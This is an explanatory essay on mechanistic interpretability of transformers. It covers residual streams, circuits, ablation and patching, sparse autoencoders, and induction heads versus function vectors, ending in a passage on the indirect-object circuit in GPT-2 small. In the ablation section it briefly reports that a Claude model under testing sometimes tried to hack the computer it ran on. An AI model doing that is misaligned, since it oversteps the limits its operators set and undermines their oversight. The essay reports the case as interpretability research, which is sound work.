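# What circuits and other low-level components explain about the capabilities of large transformer models

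## Transformers, circuits and the question of what they explain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Programmers do not write the procedures these networks follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities it produces.

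Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those mechanisms from the trained network, much as an engineer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have found parts of transformers that do something a person can describe in a few sentences and could have programmed by hand. There is disagreement about whether such parts account for much of what large models can do, and part of it is about what should count as an explanation.

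### From a token to a prediction

A model receives the words "The capital of Peru is" and continues with "Lima". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The list may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

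A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to the current one. For each head, one learned matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query, a second turns the stream at each position up to that point into a key, and a third produces a value, which is the material the head can move. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The softmax function converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted mixture of values to the stream by way of a fourth matrix. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

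$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. At the final word of the Peru prompt, a head might give most of its weight to "Peru" and bring information about that country forward. Queries and keys fix where the information comes from. Values and the output matrix fix what gets moved, and because the two jobs separate mathematically, researchers can study each on its own.

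The layer's other part, the feed-forward block (called the "MLP" in many papers), works on one position at a time. Each neuron in it takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. Some neurons might respond to the combination of "capital" and "Peru" and add a vector that makes "Lima" more likely as the next token. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 96 of these layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

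Because each component adds to the stream, a person can read very small transformers almost directly from their weights. Elhage and colleagues did so by multiplying out each path from input to output. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds patterns in which an earlier token makes some later continuation more likely. With two layers, the output of one head can influence another, and the team found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The team hoped that simple patterns like these would carry over to much larger models. But the toy models left out feed-forward blocks, with which the team had had far less success, and the team called this omission a major weakness of the work.

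### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a specific behaviour. For the Peru prompt, a proposed circuit might consist of the head that brings "Peru" to the last position and the neurons that turn a country into its capital. Saying that these components produce the answer is a causal claim, which observation alone cannot settle. Attention weights in particular can mislead, as Sharkey and colleagues note. A head may put nearly all its weight on "Peru" and still make no difference to the answer.

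The two standard tests of a component are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the researcher switches the component off, or fixes its output at the average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model does. If "Lima" is no longer the top prediction without the head, the head mattered on that prompt. Activation patching is more specific, because it tests what information the component carries. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Kenya is", saves the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the Peru prompt. If the answer changes to "Nairobi", the head was carrying the identity of the country. If it stays "Lima", that information probably reaches the answer by another route.

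Results of either kind need careful interpretation. Ablating the component that normally produces an answer may have little effect if the network has another route to the same answer. Ablation can also do damage for reasons unrelated to the component's function, by putting later layers into a state that never arose in training. And researchers can label a component correctly but misjudge what it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of the field from September 2026, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Anthropic's researchers found that internal signals for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When they suppressed the signals, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the signals had been part of the computation that restrained it.

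### Features and the tools for finding them

Any such test depends on how the model is divided into parts, and the obvious parts, neurons and attention heads, work poorly because a single one can do several unrelated jobs. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations, usually spread over many neurons, that represent something a person can name. Bereska and Gavves prefer a definition that doesn't depend on human concepts, in which a feature is any unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent ones. They warn that the features of very capable models may match no human concept. If so, a search for nameable features will miss some of the features these models use.

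Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A toy network makes the effect visible. It takes a vector $x$ of, say, five features, squeezes it into two numbers, and tries to restore the original:

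$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. If the features rarely occur together, the network can represent all five in overlapping directions, with occasional errors. A large transformer has far more to represent. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the residual stream has to carry the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

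A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It converts the model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input, and rebuilds the activations from that list. The method caused great excitement in 2023 and some disappointment afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to the label.

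A transcoder has the same sparse form, but researchers train it to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It can then stand in for the layer, which lets them trace how one feature affects another. However, a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the layer's. A July 2025 paper on this kind of unfaithfulness, summarized as "When transcoders go awry," is listed in the index of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work.

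An attribution graph combines such pieces into a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its output for a single prompt. A graph for the Peru prompt might show a feature for Peru and a feature for capital cities both feeding one that promotes "Lima". That would be evidence about that prompt, but a claim about how the model recalls capitals in general would need many more graphs or some further test.

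### What there is to explain

The models' abilities have grown a great deal since this work began. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from an internal model. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open statement about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had written out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form in 30 hours, and had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The same kinds of model can also hold conversations on almost any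 subject, which no program before deep learning could do, though people are now so used to this ability that it is easy to overlook.

On one view, abilities like these consist of a great many understandable parts working together, so each part that researchers identify is progress towards explaining the whole. The transformer's additive structure gives this view some support, since it lets researchers study parts separately. Further support comes from a common assumption in deep learning, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as fundamental to the field, that networks generalise to new cases because they reuse the same computation across many of them. If so, a modest number of shared mechanisms might explain a large range of behaviour. Researchers are also finding more of these structures. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points to models that represent the days of the week and the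 months as loops and the years of history as a smooth curve, and to a genomic model whose activations lay out the entire tree of life. Its researchers also report discovering a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which, if it holds up, would go beyond recovering structure that people already knew about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, set out the opposing view in the terms of a prediction market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. He expected that researchers would by then have decoded only the sort of internal steps that AI programs could already perform in 2006, and none of what lets a language model invent a joke or carry on a realistic conversation. On this view, the parts found so far are real, but older software had them too and was not very capable.

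How far we can generalise from the known parts of a network depends on whether they are a fair sample. Researchers tend to choose behaviours that they can score, often ones with a single correct next token, and they look for mechanisms they will recognise. Such a search would find simple, familiar procedures even if most of the network were neither. There is at least one good counterexample. A small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which Sharkey and colleagues cite as a strategy that people understood only in retrospect. Researchers can therefore come to understand a learned method that they did not expect. A sceptic will answer that this method still relied on mathematics they already knew, since Fourier analysis is two centuries old.

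The sides also disagree about how much a capability depends on the way parts combine. A model writes a long proof over thousands of passes through the network, each drawing on text that earlier passes produced, while a typical circuit describes what happens within one pass. Someone could know every circuit on a list and still be unable to explain why the proof took one approach rather than another.

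People also expect different things from an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal. Fairly modest achievements can meet the second condition. For example, a researcher who has found the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to cats can build a useful monitor from it. But, as Astral Codex Ten remarks of such probes, the researcher learns very little from this about how the model might answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine.

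### Three questions for any finding

The argument is easier to have about particular findings, and the same three questions apply to each. What is the mechanism, and could a person write it? How much of the capability does it account for, and by which test? What does it leave unexplained?

A mechanism is hand-codable if a programmer could write the same procedure without training a network. The sceptics have a stricter condition in mind, that a programmer could write a program with the whole capability.

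The share of a capability that a circuit explains is harder to determine, because researchers measure at least three different things. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Coverage is the share of the capability that the explanation accounts for, across all the inputs where the capability appears. A mechanism is load-bearing if removing it destroys the capability. These three need not rise and fall together, as an invented example shows.

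Suppose a model gives the right plural for each of 1,000 English nouns. A researcher studies 100 regular ones and proposes a circuit made up of a head that brings the noun to the final position and a group of neurons that adds an "s". With everything else in the model held at its average output, the circuit matches the model on 98 of the 100 nouns, so its faithfulness on them is excellent. It matches the model on only 620 of the full 1,000, a coverage of 62%, because it produces plurals like "childs" and "citys".

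Next the researcher restores the rest of the model and ablates only the neurons that add the "s". The model still gets 97 of the 100 regular nouns right, because other layers hold a memorised list of common plurals. The neurons do carry out the procedure, but the model can form almost all of these plurals without them. Ablating the head instead makes almost every plural fail, including irregular ones, because the noun no longer reaches the place where the answer forms. The entire capability depends on the head, but the head's role explains almost nothing about how the model forms plurals.

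A percentage therefore means little without knowing which parts of the network the researchers ran, on which inputs, and what they did with the rest. The choice of capability matters just as much, because producing 62 per cent of plurals is a tiny fraction of writing English. The circuit leaves 380 of the nouns unexplained. It also doesn't explain how the memorised list works or how the network computes that the sentence needs a plural, and these gaps are harder to quantify.

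## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

People can give a language model a new task by including a few examples of it in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo", although the prompt doesn't contain the word "capital" and the model's weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and a test with a handful of examples "few-shot". GPT-3 drew wide attention to the ability in 2020, because one model could translate, do sums and answer questions without separate training for each.

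The best-known proposal for how models learn from examples in the prompt starts with induction heads, the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. The induction circuit is small enough to build by hand.

### Building the circuit

Given a start-of-text marker followed by "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token, the induction circuit should predict B, because B followed A last time. A single attention head can't do this, because its scores depend only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions it compares, and the embedding of B doesn't record that A came just before it. An earlier head has to add that information.

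A programmer could reserve four blocks of entries in the residual stream: one for the token at this position, one for the position's number, one for the token before it, and one for the prediction. The last two start empty. In the first head, the query at position $i$ encodes $i-1$ and the key at position $j$ encodes $j$, so every position attends to its predecessor. The value and output matrices copy the predecessor's token into the "token before" block. The position that holds B now also records that A preceded it.

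The second head sits in a later layer. It builds its query from the current token and its keys from the "token before" block, so that its score is

$$s_{ij} = c \cdot [\,\mathrm{before}(j) = \mathrm{token}(i)\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't, and $c$ sets how sharply the head favours a match. With $c = 5$, the final A distributes its attention like this:

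| Position | Token | Token before | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The weight on position 2 is $e^5/(e^5+4)$. The head copies the token at that position, B, into the prediction block, and the model's final matrix turns it into a high score for B.

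None of these matrices depends on what A and B are, so the circuit also works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. If A had appeared three times before, followed twice by B and once by D, the head would divide its attention evenly among the three places and favour B over D by two to one.

Training produces nearly the same design. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward blocks, to recall an item's label from a list of items and labels. The first layer had large weights linking each position to the one before, and the second had large weights linking each token to the copies of it that the first head had retrieved. They proved that in a simplified version of the network, training could move the weights in only 19 directions,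 regardless of the model's size. Only three of these mattered in the end, and they correspond to the steps above: attend to the predecessor, attend to the match, and output what is there. A network that could adjust only those three numbers learned the task slightly faster.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, seems to contain a different program for the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches that copy's position number, and that a later head adds one to the number and attends to that position. Someone who sees only the behaviour can't tell which program a model is running.

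### The 2022 conjecture

The paper is famous for the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Olsson and colleagues, all at Anthropic, studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and saved copies of each during training. They could not identify the circuit from the weights of models with feed-forward blocks, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens repeated once and looked for heads that, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to predict it.

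To measure in-context learning they compared the model's loss early and late in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The measure, which later papers call the token-loss difference, is

$$\Delta L = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. It is large when the model benefits a lot from the text in between.

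In every model with more than one layer, this number jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. The jump left a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't show the jump.

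A passage from Harry Potter gives some idea of what the models had learned. After the jump they were much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. They were worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would be, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

The timing might be a coincidence, so the team also tested the link by changing the models. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before, which let a single head do what normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it sooner. The team also ablated heads one by one in small models. In those without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads.

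The evidence for large models was weaker. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the model does. It relied instead on correlation, extrapolation from the small models, and examples of induction heads that did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word that came next in the other language's version of the sentence. Another worked on lines like "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its type. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. For "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of a month and then an animal, and much less to "grey bird", which shares a word.

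These heads suggested how a copying rule could do more than repeat exact text. The plain rule completes A B … A with B. A fuzzy rule would complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If A\* is an English word and A is its French equivalent, the same operation translates. The circuit would hardly need to change, as long as earlier layers represented similar things in similar ways. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for this as preliminary and indirect. The alternative they took most seriously was that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time as these heads and contribute more to learning from the prompt.

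"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists as a curiosity that, after the jump, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 in every model, from a tiny two-layer one to the largest. This result looks more important in hindsight. Bigger models predicted all tokens better, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Large models are far better than two-layer ones at picking up a task from examples, so a measure that gives them the same score probably doesn't measure that ability.

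### Regular expressions and modus ponens

The paper also provoked an argument about whether the mechanism would be interesting even if the conjecture were true. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long critique on the AI Alignment Forum, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie (2023) wrote that researchers were "maybe on track to retro engineer the mechanism of regex in LLMs". Regular expressions, or regex, are search patterns programmers use to find text of a given form. Ségerie admitted that the remark expressed a feeling rather than a real argument. His more substantial criticism comes later in the post, where he points out that ordinary testing was enough to reveal the sudden gain in copying, and that people studied induction heads in the first place because they were easy to study.

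A commenter replied that this greatly understated the importance of the result. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", also applies a fixed pattern to whatever symbols it is given, and much of logic rests on it. The commenter saw induction heads as evidence that something like reasoning emerges inside models as they grow.

The comparison with regular expressions is fair for the literal circuit. The pattern `(.)(.).*\1$` matches the string "ABCA" and captures the answer, B, in its second group. It works for any letters, so the ability to handle new symbols does not set induction heads apart. The parallel with modus ponens is looser, since the fact that B once followed A doesn't guarantee that it will do so again, which is why the heads are named after inductive reasoning. But if the fuzzy version did most in-context learning, the commenter would have had a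 good point, because a very simple rule, applied to learned concepts instead of letters, would produce much of what looks like thinking. So the disagreement depended largely on how much these heads do in large models.

### Heads that carry the task

By 2024 there was a rival mechanism. Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, had found that models condense the task in a prompt into a vector, now usually called a function vector. To extract one, researchers run the model on many prompts for a single task, such as naming capitals, and average the output of certain attention heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these averages,

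$$v_t = \sum_{a \in H} \bar{a}_t$$

where $H$ is the set of heads and $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$. They then add $v_t$ to the residual stream in a run whose prompt contains no useful examples, and the model names capitals anyway. An induction head supplies a token that is already in the prompt. A function vector tells later layers what to do with a token, and the answer itself can come from knowledge in the weights.

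Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the open Pythia series, four versions of GPT-2, and Meta's Llama 2. They gave every head in each model two scores. The induction score uses a string of 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. It adds up the attention that the head pays, from each repeated token, to the token that came next the first time:

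$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 strings and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

For the function-vector score, they took a prompt with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that Greece might go with Beijing. This spoils the model's performance. They then replaced the output of one head with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and recorded how far the correct answer $y$ recovered:

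$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A high score means the head alone can restore some of the lost information about the task.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The two kinds of head are therefore mostly different, but their scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

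Because of this correlation, someone who removes the strongest induction heads will also remove a few heads that carry function vectors, and may blame the damage on the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. The first time, they removed the highest-scoring heads, from 1% to 20% of the total, by replacing each head's output with its average. The second time, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

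In the simple version, both ablations hurt performance more than removing heads at random, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. With the exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads remained very damaging, and the gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so earlier researchers working on small models had some reason to credit induction heads.

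The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where they attend, which may not affect the output. Function-vector heads should therefore matter more on a few-shot test, even with new tasks. This bias doesn't explain why removing the induction heads hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

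### Two measures, two answers

The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in the larger models, where removing induction heads lowered it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed with model size. Olsson and colleagues were therefore right about the token-loss difference, which is what they measured. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that it is distinct from few-shot learning, and that this distinction accounts for most of the conflict between the two papers.

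The measures give different results because ordinary documents repeat names, phrases and bits of code. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A model that learns to copy can therefore improve its predictions for almost a third of the tokens it is trained on. It will also improve more at the 500th token than at the 50th, because there is more earlier text to copy from. But copying doesn't help a model name the capital of Egypt when the examples in the prompt are about Greece and China, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

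When the team recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts where neither token could be predicted by copying, the sudden jump disappeared. This difference, which had been taken as evidence that induction heads were the source of in-context learning, had mostly measured copying.

### How a model might compute a function vector

Researchers can write out the induction circuit in full, but they know a function vector mainly by its effects. Its definition doesn't explain how the heads get from a few pairs of words to a vector that means "name the capital", or how later layers combine that vector with "Egypt" to produce "Cairo".

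Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a partial answer for one very simple task. They gave Llama3-70B, a model ten times the size of the largest in the 12-model comparison, sequences of random tokens that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. For example, after "pen lamp pen" and "fork tree fork", "ship moon" should continue with "ship". With two examples in the prompt, the model completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

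They propose that it does so in three steps. Heads in early layers assign each token a role based on the tokens that it matches, so that "pen" and "fork" both become A. Heads in the middle layers, which the team calls symbolic induction heads, then continue the sequence of roles, predicting A after A B A, A B A, A B. Finally, heads in later layers look up which token has the role A in the unfinished example and output "ship".

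To test the middle step, the researchers used activation patching with pairs of prompts in which the answer is the same word but has a different role. The sequence "lamp pen pen, tree fork fork, moon ship" also continues with "ship", but here "ship" has the role B. Copying the output of a symbolic induction head from this prompt into the run on the earlier one should change nothing if the head carries the word "ship", but should switch the answer to "moon" if it carries the role B. The model's scores shifted toward "moon". Ablating heads of any of the three types quickly destroyed performance. The roles weren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular tokens.

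Symbolic induction closely resembles the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues had conjectured, but different heads perform it. Across the whole model, heads' scores for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.13 with their scores for ordinary induction, but 0.82 with their function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues infer that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. The 0.82 correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both scores measure the effect of swapping a head's output on the same two rules. But it still suggests that models might compute some function vectors by a kind of induction over roles.

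It is unclear how far this extends. The model can find the rule in ABA and ABB patterns just by checking which tokens are identical, and the answer is always in the prompt. But to match countries with their capitals, it has to recognise a relation between "Greece" and "Athens" that it learned in training and can't find by comparing tokens in the prompt.

### Training with more copying, and with less

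Ablation shows what a finished model relies on, so induction heads could prove unimportant by that test and still have been a necessary stage in learning. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for this in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from throughout training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as strong induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

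They conjecture that induction helps the model learn the better mechanism, which later replaces it. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also consider the possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. If so, the heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them still did a lot of damage.

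If induction helps models develop the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, training them on more repeated text early on might help. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct. They inserted snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They started with about one snippet for every two documents and steadily reduced the rate to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each with the same amount of computation as a model trained only on natural text.

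In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction appear two or three layers earlier and in slightly more heads, but few-shot performance barely changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best of the 0.5-billion-parameter models with snippets averaged 23.9, compared with 23.6 without them. At 1 billion parameters the averages were 24.3 and 24.2, and on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained on natural text was clearly better. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, though less so as model size increased.

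Sabry and Belz conclude that it is possible to elicit a mechanism in a model without making the model depend on it. The results from the smaller models support this, but the largest size is a poor test because the snippets did not increase induction there. By their count, 12 of the heads they examined in the natural-text model had a positive copying score, compared with 6 in the best of the models with snippets. So the model with more induction heads did better on the simple tasks, as one would expect from the 2022 conjecture.

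Their ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the top induction heads lowered the score on the simple tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 8.7 to 14.5% in the models with snippets. Removing random heads from the natural-text model lowered its score by 4.0%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the models with snippets spread their copying more evenly over several heads, which could partly compensate for one another, while the natural-text model depended on a few dominant ones. These results may not contradict the finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy, because the ablation did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors, and such heads were responsible for most of the apparent effect in the 12-model comparison.

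Şahin and colleagues did the opposite experiment. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters in the usual way, except that whenever a token completed a pair that had already occurred in the context, they left it out of the loss. The model therefore gained nothing by learning to copy. They named the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They then compared the result with an ordinary model trained on the same data:

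| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random string, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example has the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens in training still continued 93.5% of the random strings, so training on fewer tokens does not fully explain the drop in copying.

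All 34 tasks require the model to supply knowledge or a transformation itself, but some have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The last row of the table shows results for prompts where it doesn't appear, and there the HAPAX model does better than the ordinary model. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the correct answer no longer appeared in the examples, so most of its apparent skill on those tasks had been copying.

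The HAPAX model never had the sudden jump, yet it began to learn from examples in the prompt at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. It also developed function-vector heads, which mattered for its performance. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that models must master copying before they can learn from examples.

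Accuracy was low in absolute terms (around 5% on translation), so the experiment provides little evidence about the more impressive kinds of in-context learning. HAPAX also didn't remove induction entirely. Several heads still attended to the right place, although most of the strongest ones now made the token there *less* likely. A defender of the stepping-stone idea could argue that matching is the useful part of induction, and that some of it survived.

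### Part, stage or by-product

The induction circuit is part of a model's ability to do tasks whose answer is somewhere in the prompt. To repeat an unfamiliar name or reuse a variable from earlier in a program, a model needs some way to find the token and copy it. The HAPAX model, which was not trained to copy, did worse on all but one of these tasks that showed a clear difference. A person could write this mechanism, and it accounts for much of the model's ability on such tasks.

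Induction heads seem to be mostly a by-product for tasks where the model has to supply the answer, such as naming a capital, at least in ordinary models above a billion parameters. They may be a common stage in the development of function vectors, but HAPAX suggests that models can manage without it. A plausible explanation for why some heads change function is that models learn copying first because it helps predict so much of the training text. Heads that already compare the current position with earlier ones are then easy to adapt for something more elaborate.

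The balance also depends on how developers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two variants. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training, until it had 36. The looped model passed its data through one block of layers twice. When the researchers removed induction heads but kept the main function-vector heads, few-shot performance fell further in both variants than in the ordinary model, at least when they removed many heads. In the grown model, this is probably because induction heads form early and the duplication then multiplies them. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Even so, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot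 performance in all three models.

With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model also beat the ordinary model by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Solving these problems is closer than naming capitals to what people use in-context learning for. But the ablations covered only 19 short few-shot tasks and the prediction of ordinary text, so we don't know whether induction heads, function vectors or something else produced the gain. We also don't know how a model applies the method from a worked solution to a new problem, where it has to choose what to do at each step.

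## The circuit that picks a name in GPT-2 small

Most people would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does the same. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does it, from the names in the prompt to the final scores for the next word. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the circuit-finding literature.

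The proposed rule has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that appears more than once, and output the one that remains. In Python it takes two lines:

```python
def indirect_object(names):      # e.g. ["Mary", "John", "John"]
    return [n for n in names if names.count(n) == 1][0]
```

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a single-layer transformer with two attention heads can learn a symbolic version of the task perfectly. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that take part in the task in GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text.

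### Seven kinds of head

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct connections to a chosen later component. They took the replacement outputs from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that connection mattered. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and repeated this step to trace the circuit further back.

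| Kind of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Does the same job by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Brings that signal to the last position and steers the name movers away from "John" |
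| Name mover | 3 | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly takes over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is most direct for the name movers. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the correct name. In a calculation of what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

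The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") send the name movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The team separated these by inserting the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, came close to

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

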